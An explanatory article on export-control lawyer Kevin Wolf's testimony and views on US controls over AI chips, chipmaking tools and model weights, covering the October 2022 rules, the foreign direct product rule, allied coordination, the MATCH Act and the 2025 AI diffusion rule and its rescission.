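# Kevin Wolf on export controls for AI chips and technology

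## Who Kevin Wolf is and how US export controls work

Kevin Wolf is an American lawyer who specialises in export controls, the government rules on which goods, software and know-how may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. As Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from 2010 to 2017, he was in charge of export policy and licensing at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of commercial goods with military uses. He is now a partner at the law firm Akin and a non-resident senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Congressional committees have repeatedly asked Wolf to explain how the rules work and where they fail.

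He entered the field about a year after finishing law school in 1992, when the Cold War control system was winding up, and his first bosses had worked in that system for decades. A biographical note for one of his hearings, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Kevin Wolf*, names him as one of the primary architects of Export Control Reform, the Obama administration's overhaul of the rules on military goods. (The commission advises Congress on relations with China.)

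Wolf also advises US semiconductor and other high-technology companies on complying with the rules he testifies about, according to *Kevin J. Wolf*, Akin's profile of him. His written testimony routinely states that the views are his own and that he is not advocating for anyone else. Still, his clients would like Congress to believe his recurring claim that US-only controls end up hurting US companies. He also often proposes that allied governments adopt matching controls, which would help those clients against foreign competitors but would not free them from any restriction.

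His main testimony on China began before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2019. He then testified before the US-China commission in September 2021, Senate Banking again in February 2023, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in May 2023, and the commission again in May 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) lists him as a witness for a House hearing on chipmaking tools in November 2025.

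### Exports and licences

In *Modernizing Export Controls*, Wolf (2018) gave a House committee a one-sentence definition of export controls and said that the sentence was his entire professional life. He defined them as rules, imposed for national security and foreign policy reasons, on how US and foreign persons export, reexport and transfer commodities, technology, software and services to different destinations and end users and for different end uses.

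Under US export controls, an export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport moves a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, and a transfer moves it to a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. None of these requires a physical shipment or a sale. For example, emailing a chip design to an engineer in Shanghai is an export of technology.

A licence is the government's permission for such a transaction. The exporter applies to BIS and describes the item, the recipient and the intended use, and officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application. Most trade needs no licence because most goods raise no security concern. The government cannot inspect every box or email, so the system depends on companies working out when they need a licence and on their fear of penalties if they get it wrong. This is why Wolf often stresses clear drafting.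 While still in office, he told the House small business committee that people cannot comply with rules they do not understand (Wolf 2016, *Export Control Reform*).

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They mainly cover "dual-use" items, which have both ordinary commercial uses and military or weapons uses. Wolf's standard example is a machine tool that can cut a part for an airliner or the skin of a missile. The State Department runs a separate, stricter system for sensitive military equipment, and the Treasury runs most financial sanctions.

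### One chip shipment, four kinds of control

In *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Wolf (2023) described export controls as having three legs: the item, the end use and the end user. The glossary in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Wolf, 2024) adds controls on what Americans may do. To see how these controls differ, suppose a US company wants to send a thousand AI chips to a buyer in China.

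The company first checks the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. Under this *list-based* control, the company needs a licence if its chips are powerful enough to meet the description, however innocent the buyer. BIS revises the list as technology changes, most recently with a rule on 16 November 2026. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule also covers some remote use of computing power in foreign data centres.

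If the chips are weaker and fall outside the list, the company can normally ship them without a licence. But it needs one if it knows that the buyer will build them into a supercomputer in China, because an *end-use* control in the EAR restricts that use whatever the item.

Suppose next that the chips are weak and the purpose is harmless, but the buyer is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports generally need a licence. The *end-user* control then applies, and for most listed companies it covers everything subject to the EAR, including items that anyone else could buy freely. BIS can also tell an individual exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence, without changing the rules for everyone else. Practitioners call this the "is informed" process.

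Finally, US controls can apply even when no American product is involved. If the Chinese buyer has its chips made at an advanced factory in China instead of importing them, and the factory's tools contain nothing American, a US engineer who flies in to keep those tools running still needs a licence, because a *US-person* control applies to the person. When Wolf described this power in 2018, it covered only help with weapons of mass destruction. The October 2022 chip rules extended it to advanced semiconductor production.

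Factories outside the United States make most leading AI chips, but two rules bring some foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction. The de minimis rule covers goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and the foreign direct product rule covers those made with US technology or software, or with equipment derived from either. BIS widened the second rule in August 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei. That rule could apply very widely. Wolf said in 2024 that every semiconductor on the planet is made partly with equipment derived from US technology.

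In 2018, Wolf explained why there are so many kinds of export control. He said that controls on everything, everywhere, are easy to write and right for what he called military crown jewels, but do more harm than good for the rest. If an item is already sold around the world, listing it achieves little, and a control on particular users or uses may work better. Such controls are more complex, because officials have to identify the threat before they can write a narrow rule, and exporters have to find out what their customers are doing. Wolf (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, warned that end-use controls are inherently hard for companies to build into their compliance programmes, and wanted compliance staff and prosecutors to test new ones before they took effect.

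### Export Control Reform

Wolf's largest project in government dealt with how items were divided between the State and Commerce lists. State's US Munitions List contained broad "basket" categories, which covered parts without naming each one. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security speech, these categories accounted for about half of the 85,000 licences that State issued each year.

President Obama ordered a review of the whole system in August 2009, and in April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a plan that officials came to call the four singles. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* lists them as one licensing agency, one control list, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. In practice the administration concentrated on the lists. Over seven years, hundreds of experts went through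 the military categories. Items that gave the United States a critical or significant military advantage stayed with State. Less sensitive items, including many ordinary parts, moved to a new "600 series" on the Commerce list, where BIS could apply different rules to different countries. Wolf told a House panel that tens of thousands of items would move, SpaceNews reported.

This was largely deregulation for trade with allies, but Wolf defended it on security grounds. Under the old rules, allied manufacturers had good reason to avoid American parts, since one part could bring a whole product under US control. As a result, the US defence industry lost sales and allied equipment was less compatible. Licensing officers also spent their time on applications they never refused, for minor parts going to allied factories, which left less time for shipments that might do damage. Wolf has said he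 never accepted that controls should "balance" security against economics. In his view, security comes first, and a control that is too broad harms security by weakening the industry that supplies the military.

Wolf was assessing his own work when he told Congress in 2018 that it had improved national security, and he gave reasons to expect a benefit but did not measure one. Measurement may not have been possible. In 2024 he told the US-China commission that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

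The lesson Wolf draws most often from those years is that someone senior has to state the objective first. When his team was unsure whether a change belonged in the reform, they went back to Gates's 2010 speech. He cited this example in 2021 and 2023 to argue that controls on China needed an equally clear statement of purpose. He also recommends that agencies give allies the same message. For the first several years, officials from Defense, State and Commerce presented the reform abroad together.

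The government never created the single agency, which Wolf still wants. More relevantly for AI, he conceded in 2018 that his colleagues had wanted to review the dual-use list from top to bottom, as they had the military one, but that military priorities and limited resources had prevented it. They did study a few new commercial technologies, including 3D printing and driverless vehicles, and found it very hard to say which parts deserved control.

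### COCOM, the four regimes and "classical" controls

The dual-use list that Wolf's team left largely alone reflected a view of national security from the 1990s. The Cold War view had been broader. In 1949 the United States, Britain and France conceived the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a Paris-based group that Western governments used to restrict trade with communist states. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains the military reasoning. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and did not want to try, so it relied on better technology as a "force multiplier", which meant keeping that technology, commercial or not, from the Soviet Union. (US officials revived the phrase in 2022 to justify controls on computing.) COCOM's members even coordinated on individual licences. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New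 Cold War* points out that they also benefited from the communist economies' choice to trade little with the West, an advantage that nobody has against China today.

COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It works alongside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. In each of these four regimes, the members agree by consensus on a list of items, write it into their own laws and then decide for themselves which licences to grant. Items are listed because they have some inherent connection to a weapon, not to target particular countries.

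Wolf calls controls of this type "classical". They suit missiles well because engineers can take a missile apart, identify the components, software and know-how that went into it, and give the allies a list. A control on a radiation-hardened chip that a missile needs to function is classical. Wolf would call a control on an ordinary commercial chip in the computer that helped design the missile "strategic", meaning that it reaches back along the supply chain to deny a particular country a capability.

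In February 2023 Wolf told the Senate that the classical system had fitted its time for two reasons. Officials in the 1990s could usually tell a civil application from a military one, and the technologies behind advanced weapons were more likely to come from defence contractors than from commercial firms. Both conditions have weakened, the first partly because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial technology is also used to modernise the armed forces. Wolf acknowledges that his history is simplified, because the United States still occasionally imposed strategic controls unilaterally after the Cold War, particularly on exports related to commercial satellites.

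Allied governments still have export control laws written around the regimes' lists, so most of them have little authority to control anything else. The lists are hard to change because Wassenaar needs consensus and Russia is a member. By 2023 Wolf was asking the Senate to support an additional regime.

### The 2018 Act and "emerging and foundational" technologies

Congress gave the United States the broader authority that its allies lack. The previous statute, from 1979, lapsed in 2001, and presidents then kept the EAR in force by declaring an emergency every year. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the system a permanent legal basis. Wolf supported it and called the bill's statement of policy perfect. He has quoted that statement ever since on the point that controls are most effective when they are multilateral, and that unilateral controls on widely available items generally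 work less well.

Section 4817 of the Act requires a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that no regime already lists. Before imposing a control, officials have to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would keep it from spreading. They also have to publish a draft for public comment, chiefly because companies know far more than the government about what foreign competitors sell.

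A control under this section starts as a US-only measure. The government then has three years to persuade the relevant regime to adopt it or to decide that keeping it unilaterally is consistent with national security. Wolf traces this arrangement to the 0Y521 series, a procedure he created at BIS in 2012. It let the agency control a newly discovered technology immediately, as long as the United States later took the control to the regimes. The 2012 procedure skipped public comment to save time.

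Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", or say what "national security" meant once weapons were no longer the test. Wolf appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2019, ten months after the Act became law, at a hearing on Chinese threats and controls on technology and investment. By then BIS had published a list of fields to examine, including AI, advanced semiconductors and quantum computing, but the administration had not settled what purpose the controls should serve. BIS did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020. By October 2020 the administration had added more than 35 controls on emerging technologies, and Wolf gives it credit for them, but they went through the regimes in the usual way.

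In 2021 he told the US-China commission that without a definition nobody could say whether BIS was moving too slowly or too fast. He gave AI as one example of why the task was so hard, because it consists of know-how that people around the world create with widely available tools and share across borders every day, rather than an object, such as a missile, that can be taken apart. He also warned that if the government announces what it plans to control, companies may move that work abroad before the rule is in place, which he called the export control Heisenberg effect.

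BIS issued the October 2022 chip rules under other powers in the Act, not section 4817. Wolf told the Senate in February 2023 that this let BIS publish the rules without first seeking comments. He said the rules were in substance exactly the kind of control Congress had been discussing when it wrote the section.

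## The October 2022 chip rules and the case for acting with allies

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the kind of statement of purpose Wolf had been asking for. Sullivan said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The new aim gave officials no reason to release older technology as the frontier advanced, which they could do under the sliding scale.

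BIS issued its chip rules three weeks later. Wolf told the US-China commission in May 2024 that they were meant to stop or delay the development and production of four things in China:

- advanced semiconductors
- the equipment that makes semiconductors
- computing chips important to AI
- supercomputers

Wolf said the administration had decided that China's ability to make these things was itself a security threat. Officials therefore did not need to link a particular chip to a particular weapon.

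Wolf often has to explain this at conferences in allied countries, where people ask him what flash memory has to do with a nuclear weapon. He starts with a missile and works backward. Engineers need a supercomputer to design a better missile, and the supercomputer needs advanced chips. The missile may also need AI to react faster, and developing that AI takes more chips. Factories need special tools to make the chips, and those tools need components and maintenance. Wolf says the United States is controlling "the thing to make the thing" at several steps in this chain.

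This account could justify controls on most of an industrial economy, since most industries contribute at least indirectly to making missiles. Wolf would limit the controls to "force-multiplying" technologies, those that improve many weapons at once. He treats the exact thresholds as a separate question that industry and government have to keep working on. He reports that most listeners say they understand US motives better after hearing his explanation. But he concedes that most people he meets abroad, apart from a small number of officials in close allies, do not accept the need for the controls. One comment he hears is that North Korea is a threat but China is a market.

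### What the rules cover

The October 2022 rules combined the four kinds of control. BIS put powerful AI chips and certain chipmaking tools on its control list for China. It also required a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The rules define advanced chips as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer processes), DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS expanded the Entity List's restrictions to cover more foreign-made goods going to Chinese supercomputer developers. Because of the US-person control, American toolmakers stopped servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories.

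BIS decides which AI chips are powerful enough to control using a measure it now calls total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models when BIS wrote the rule, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 gives the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a lower precision.

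The 2022 control applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 for the Chinese market, which had the A100's processing speed but a 400-gigabyte-per-second connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 under control, and added a test of performance per unit of chip area to cover smaller chips that buyers could combine.

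The 2023 update also dealt with ways around the original rules. Among the main changes, Wolf lists licence requirements for shipments to the Middle East and other places from which chips might reach China, and for shipments anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. BIS also put Chinese designers of AI chips on the Entity List and restricted the use of their designs.

In December 2024 BIS issued a new rule on chipmaking tools. According to Chris McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), BIS had learned that overseas subsidiaries of US and allied companies could sell certain tools to some listed Chinese factories without a licence, although their parent companies could not. McGuire worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The rule applied to foreign-made tools but exempted those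 from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, home to the largest foreign toolmakers.

### The foreign direct product rule

The December 2024 rule relied on a method that BIS had used against Huawei in August 2020, when it changed the foreign direct product rule. Wolf calls the idea behind that change the defining characteristic of all the significant extraterritorial controls on China and Russia that followed. Suppose, for example, that a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for a Huawei phone.

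1. The chip comes from a foreign factory, so US export rules would not normally apply to it.
2. BIS asks how the factory made it. The test is met if the factory used certain US technology or software, or if its equipment is itself a product of such technology or software.
3. BIS then asks who is involved. In the 2020 rule, the seller has to know that a listed Huawei company is a party to the sale or that the chip will go into a Huawei product.
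4. If both conditions hold, the chip is subject to the EAR, and the Taiwanese seller needs a US licence to deliver it.

Later versions have the same structure but change the product or the recipient. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate and its Singapore affiliate $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. Wolf (2023) noted in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* that this was the largest stand-alone administrative penalty in the agency's history.

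The older de minimis rule depends on what is inside the product. For China the usual threshold is 25 per cent controlled US content by value, so the rule doesn't cover a $100 million Dutch machine with $20 million of controlled American parts. BIS can lower the threshold to zero for particular goods, as it did for the tools in the December 2024 rule. A single American component, or a single chip made with US-derived equipment, is then enough to bring a machine under US controls.

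By May 2024 there were ten foreign direct product rules. Wolf suggested, as an idea to discuss, that BIS could simply presume that anything containing a semiconductor is covered if it is going to a prohibited user, use or destination. He told the commission that the rules were quite effective at disrupting production that depends on chips, and he did not object to their reach.

His objection is that foreign manufacturers can eventually remove the American content from their products and stop using American software and tools, so that Washington no longer has jurisdiction. In 2023 he added that uncertainty about future rules gives foreign customers a reason to stop using even harmless American parts. If the allies impose the same control, there is no longer a reason to remove American content, because a product without it also needs a licence.

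McGuire disputed the premise when he and Wolf appeared before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in November 2025. He said that every chipmaking tool contains an advanced chip and that nobody can make an advanced chip without US technology. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker would therefore have to remove American technology from the entire semiconductor supply chain, which he called effectively impossible. He said China is the only country trying to do so.

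For chipmaking tools in the near term, McGuire has the better argument. Allied manufacturers could escape the old military parts rules by buying components elsewhere, but the rule for chipmaking tools depends on a chip that has no substitute free of US technology. But Wolf said "eventually", and McGuire's evidence that the rule works covers a much shorter period. US toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after December 2024. This shows that American companies obeyed a new rule, not what foreign companies will do over ten years, especially if Washington ends the exemption for allies and gives them a stronger reason to look for alternatives. Wolf has not said how long he means by "eventually" or named a chip toolmaker that has redesigned its products to remove American technology.

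### What the allies have matched

Japan and the Netherlands each imposed controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in the summer of 2023. Wolf welcomed these as the first such joint controls not aimed at Russia and expected them to be quite effective. They were, however, controls on listed items. In May 2024 he named three kinds of US control that no other country had adopted:

- **End use.** No ally controlled the export of unlisted items that would help China make advanced chips, supercomputers or chipmaking equipment.
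- **Entity List.** No ally controlled exports because a company on the US Entity List was a party to the sale.
- **Services.** No ally stopped its citizens and companies from supporting those activities in China.

He said the US versions had been disruptive but were quickly becoming ineffective, for the simple reason that foreign competitors could step in.

Most of this still held 18 months later. McGuire told the House that allies had begun to restrict some additional tools going to advanced Chinese factories, whereas the United States restricts all of them. Allied companies could still sell components to Chinese toolmakers unless the parts were specially designed for a controlled machine. They also still had staff on site at advanced factories, including those of Huawei and of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Taiwan did add Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in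 June 2025. Allies still had not closed the gap on services by October 2026, when Chiu (2026) argued in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that continued allied servicing was speeding up China's work on its own lithography machines, the tools that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Chiu made the same complaint about American servicing, so the US control is also incomplete.

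There is some evidence that foreign companies gained from the difference. McGuire cites a House investigation which found that, between 2022 and 2024, the Dutch lithography company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers to whom US companies could not freely sell. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. In 2024 Wolf told the commission he had the impression that unilateral controls were already causing American job losses, but he had little data he could share.

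But the allied gap does not explain everything China was able to buy. PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China's Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025) reports the investigation's main finding that inconsistent US and allied rules allowed nearly $40 billion of legal purchases. By McGuire's figures for 2024, the three largest American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment, ASML sold over $11.5 billion, and Tokyo Electron sold over $5.5 billion.

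### Wolf's remedy

In May 2022 Wolf and Emily Weinstein, a Georgetown colleague, published an article arguing for a new export control regime alongside the existing four. Wolf has repeated the proposal in most of his testimony since. The new regime would cover weapons-related items whose control Russia can veto at Wassenaar, commercial technologies that matter strategically in China or Russia, and items used in human rights abuses. It would also coordinate controls on end uses, end users and services, where the allies differ most from the United States.

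Wolf gives two examples of governments coordinating export controls without Russia. The Australia Group, which includes neither Russia nor China, has added controls on peptide synthesisers and on software for DNA synthesis. And after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 38 governments coordinated controls on ordinary industrial goods. Wolf described that coalition to the House in May 2023 as "effectively a fifth export control regime".

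By 2024 a looser arrangement was forming. Britain, France and Spain, followed by Japan, separately imposed controls on items such as quantum computers, metal 3D printers and chipmaking equipment. Wassenaar members would probably have agreed to these controls in earlier years, but Russia and some others were blocking them. Officials informally called this approach "Wassenaar Minus One". Wolf counted it as a victory, even though it was not "a tidy new export control regime with a catchy title and a round table", and thought it was probably easier for most allies to carry out. However, the national lists do not quite match, which makes compliance harder for companies that trade in several of these countries.

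A new regime would achieve little while allied laws remained tied to the old regimes' lists. Wolf told the House in 2023 that the allies also lacked BIS's broad powers to restrict what their citizens do abroad and to target particular companies. Even a sympathetic government might therefore need new legislation before it could act. He wants the United States to agree with its allies on a standard set of powers and resources, then help them pass the necessary laws.

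Wolf would give the diplomacy to a special envoy with no other duties. In his 2024 version, the envoy would report to the White House and travel from country to country to hear objections and explain the security case for each control. He also wants allied militaries involved, because in most of these countries the trade and foreign ministries run export controls and the defence ministry has little direct role.

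To reduce some of the economic harm, he offered the commission sixteen possible incentives, though he warned that most were probably bad ideas for other reasons. They include lower tariffs, easier visas, critical minerals agreements, and priority for joining the G7. The third on his list is closer to a penalty, because the United States and the countries that had already acted could keep requiring licences to export the newly controlled items even to close allies until those allies adopted the same controls.

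### Human rights, and when to act alone

Wolf also wants allies to act together against human rights abuses, and not only in China. Mass surveillance mostly uses widely available commercial products, so he argues that a list of controlled items will not be enough and that allies also need to control end uses, end users and services. He gives DNA sequencers as one example. The Australia Group can control biological equipment connected with weapons, but it has no mandate to control sequencers on the grounds that police use them to abuse people's rights.

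This is also the clearest case in which he would not wait for anyone. He told the commission that the United States has a moral imperative to control instruments of torture, mass surveillance items and other tools of abuse, even if acting alone is less effective. He accepts unilateral controls in other cases too:

- when the United States has a unique advantage in a technology and national security requires controlling it
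- when a control is needed to prevent harm to soldiers or others
- when an emerging technology needs a control urgently and officials have good reason to expect the relevant allies to follow soon

These exceptions leave room for disagreement about chips. American companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking tool, and a supporter of the October 2022 rules could argue that this is the unique advantage Wolf has in mind. Wolf has not called for repealing those rules, and he told the House in May 2023 that he was not saying all unilateral controls are bad.

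### Persuading the allies or compelling them

At the November 2025 hearing, McGuire wanted to suspend the exemption for the 33 countries and apply the foreign direct product rule worldwide. Any country that fully matched the US controls would get its exemption back. He pointed out that Washington had used the same general approach to build the coalition against Russia, which is also Wolf's model of successful cooperation. But those governments were responding to an invasion, and many of them were in Europe. From what Wolf hears at conferences, they do not see China the same way.

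Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took a position between the two. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States was getting the "worst of both worlds", because American companies lost sales while China bought similar tools from their competitors. He wanted the United States to try diplomacy first, and to use the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy did not succeed in the near term. One of his examples was an ASML machine, the NXT:1980i, which the Dutch government let certain Chinese companies buy for making older chips. Ball said such machines were stockpiled or diverted to more advanced production lines once they were in China.

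Wolf's remarks at the hearing were more general. Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), reports that he warned lawmakers to define "loopholes" precisely and to look for measures that work without unduly harming US industry. He said the government should control an item if national security warrants it, and otherwise should not. Medill on the Hill's *House Committee Warns Export Control Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025) reports only his comments on staffing at BIS. Neither account includes a response from Wolf to McGuire on designing out US technology or on ending the exemption.

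Congress has since taken up a version of McGuire's plan. The MATCH Act, introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking tools and servicing. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor. The bill would also cut off foreign exports, servicing and technical support to every facility run by five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

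Wolf told the commission in 2024, before the bill existed, that leverage and arm-twisting alone could not produce the joint controls he wanted, because allied governments had to believe the controls served their own security. The Dutch response fits that warning so far. On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. A threat can provoke public anger and still work, though, and the 150 days will not begin unless the bill becomes law. In early December Congress was trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill before the holiday recess, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026), a report from Taiwan. A senior European official said that when the EU raised its concerns, the White House replied only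 that the bill was Congress's initiative.

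## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and the policies that followed it

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 covered China and a group of countries from which chips might be resold to it. In its last days in office, the Biden administration required a licence to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, gave two main reasons. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not import. Officials also wanted the largest clusters of chips, those able to train the most advanced AI models, to be in places where theft and diversion were less likely.

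The diffusion rule started with roughly the kind of blanket control that Wolf would reserve for the most sensitive military technology. BIS then added exceptions, most of which depended on where the buyer was headquartered.

### Who could buy how many chips

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally buy chips within those countries without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS kept its existing strict policy for China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo. The middle group was all other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore.

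BIS limited sales to the middle group by the chips' combined total processing performance. The basic cap for each country was 790 million. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models at the time, scores about 15,800, so the cap was equal to about 50,000 H100s.

| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit (total processing performance) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
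| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The last two rows refer to "validated end users", data centre operators that BIS vets once so that suppliers can ship to them without a separate licence each time. BIS set their limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. Chips shipped to these operators did not count towards the country cap, so a country with three approved national operators could in principle have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 allowed under its cap.

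Companies from the United States and its partners could apply for a more generous "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company's limit in India would therefore have grown with its total computing power, while an Indian company's limit was a fixed number of chips.

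Wolf's firm sent its clients an unsigned summary, Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), which describes the rule without judging it. His general principles don't show whether he supported the rule either. It was unilateral, because the partners received an exemption without having to adopt controls of their own. But in early 2025 a supporter could have argued that AI chips fell under his exception for technologies in which the United States has a unique advantage.

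### Model weights as exportable technology

The diffusion rule also introduced the first US export control on the weights of AI models. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer and more easily remove its safeguards.

Export control law separates "technology" from physical goods and software. In Akin's *Kevin Wolf Talks Export Controls on ITIF Podcast*, Wolf defines it as "information to do something". BIS put model weights in this category, so copying them to a server abroad became an export, even if the developer owned the server. Giving a foreign employee access to the weights inside the United States could also have counted as an export, so BIS exempted people working for companies from the United States and the 18 partners. Asking a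 chatbot a question was not an export, because the user receives an answer and the weights stay where they are.

The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, a number BIS chose as a rough proxy for capability. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for destinations outside the partner countries. Companies from partner countries could still store weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. BIS said it was strict because weights, unlike chips, are easy to copy, so a thief who steals one file can make any number of copies.

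The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal them. This threshold would have risen as open models improved, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

To cover models trained abroad, BIS adapted the foreign direct product rule it had used against Huawei. It treated a foreign data centre as a factory, the controlled chips as the factory's major components, and the model weights as the product. Wolf had raised the problem in 2021 that AI is mostly shared know-how. BIS avoided part of that problem by not controlling published research and instead controlling the chips and the trained weights, which it could locate.

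The weight control also applied to some cloud computing. BIS had said in 2023 that it was concerned about Chinese developers renting chips they could not buy, but its chip rules did not stop them. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains how the diffusion rule tried to prevent this. A Chinese company that trained a large model in an American data centre would eventually want the weights, and sending them to China would need a licence. BIS therefore told cloud providers to presume that certain training services would lead to an illegal export.

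### Rescission and the return to catch-all controls

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration also said the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime.

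Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three documents that BIS issued the same day. One advised companies on how to avoid selling chips that would end up in China. Another, on China's own AI chips, warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law because BIS believed Huawei had developed them in violation of US controls. The third was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models.

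The policy statement relied on the existing end-use and end-user rules, which practitioners call "catch-all" controls (Reed Smith, 2025). BIS warned that companies may need a licence if they know a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another embargoed country. Cloud providers that supply computing power for such a model can also fall under the rules.

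Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy 5,000 H100s and rent them to a Chinese company. Under the diffusion rule, the seller would have needed US authorisation before shipping, whatever it knew about the customer. Under the catch-all rules, it needs a licence only if it knows of a prohibited use or user. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness that such a use or user is highly probable, so the seller cannot ignore obvious signs. But a company training an ordinary commercial chatbot may give no such signs, even if the Chinese army later uses the model.

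Catch-all rules work poorly when a civilian product later gains a military use. They also leave the exporter to investigate how a product will be used, a compliance problem Wolf raised in 2021 about end-use controls.

BIS had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, but the rule remained in the regulations. A month later, one consultant was still not comfortable telling clients to ignore it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025). In mid-2026, the hosts of the Compliance Podcast Network's *Red Flags Rising* (2026) were still discussing whether the rule had actually been rescinded.

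The diffusion rule rewrote the part of the regulations that contained the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas offices. After BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some sellers apparently concluded that they could supply those offices without a licence. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 stating that they needed one. investingLive (2026), citing Reuters, reported one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips may have been shipped this way.

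According to Quartz (2026), that estimate comes from a single anonymous source, and Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for the company because Commerce had already sent it a letter about the requirement. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so other sellers may not have known about the requirement. The guidance also let data centres keep using chips they already had.

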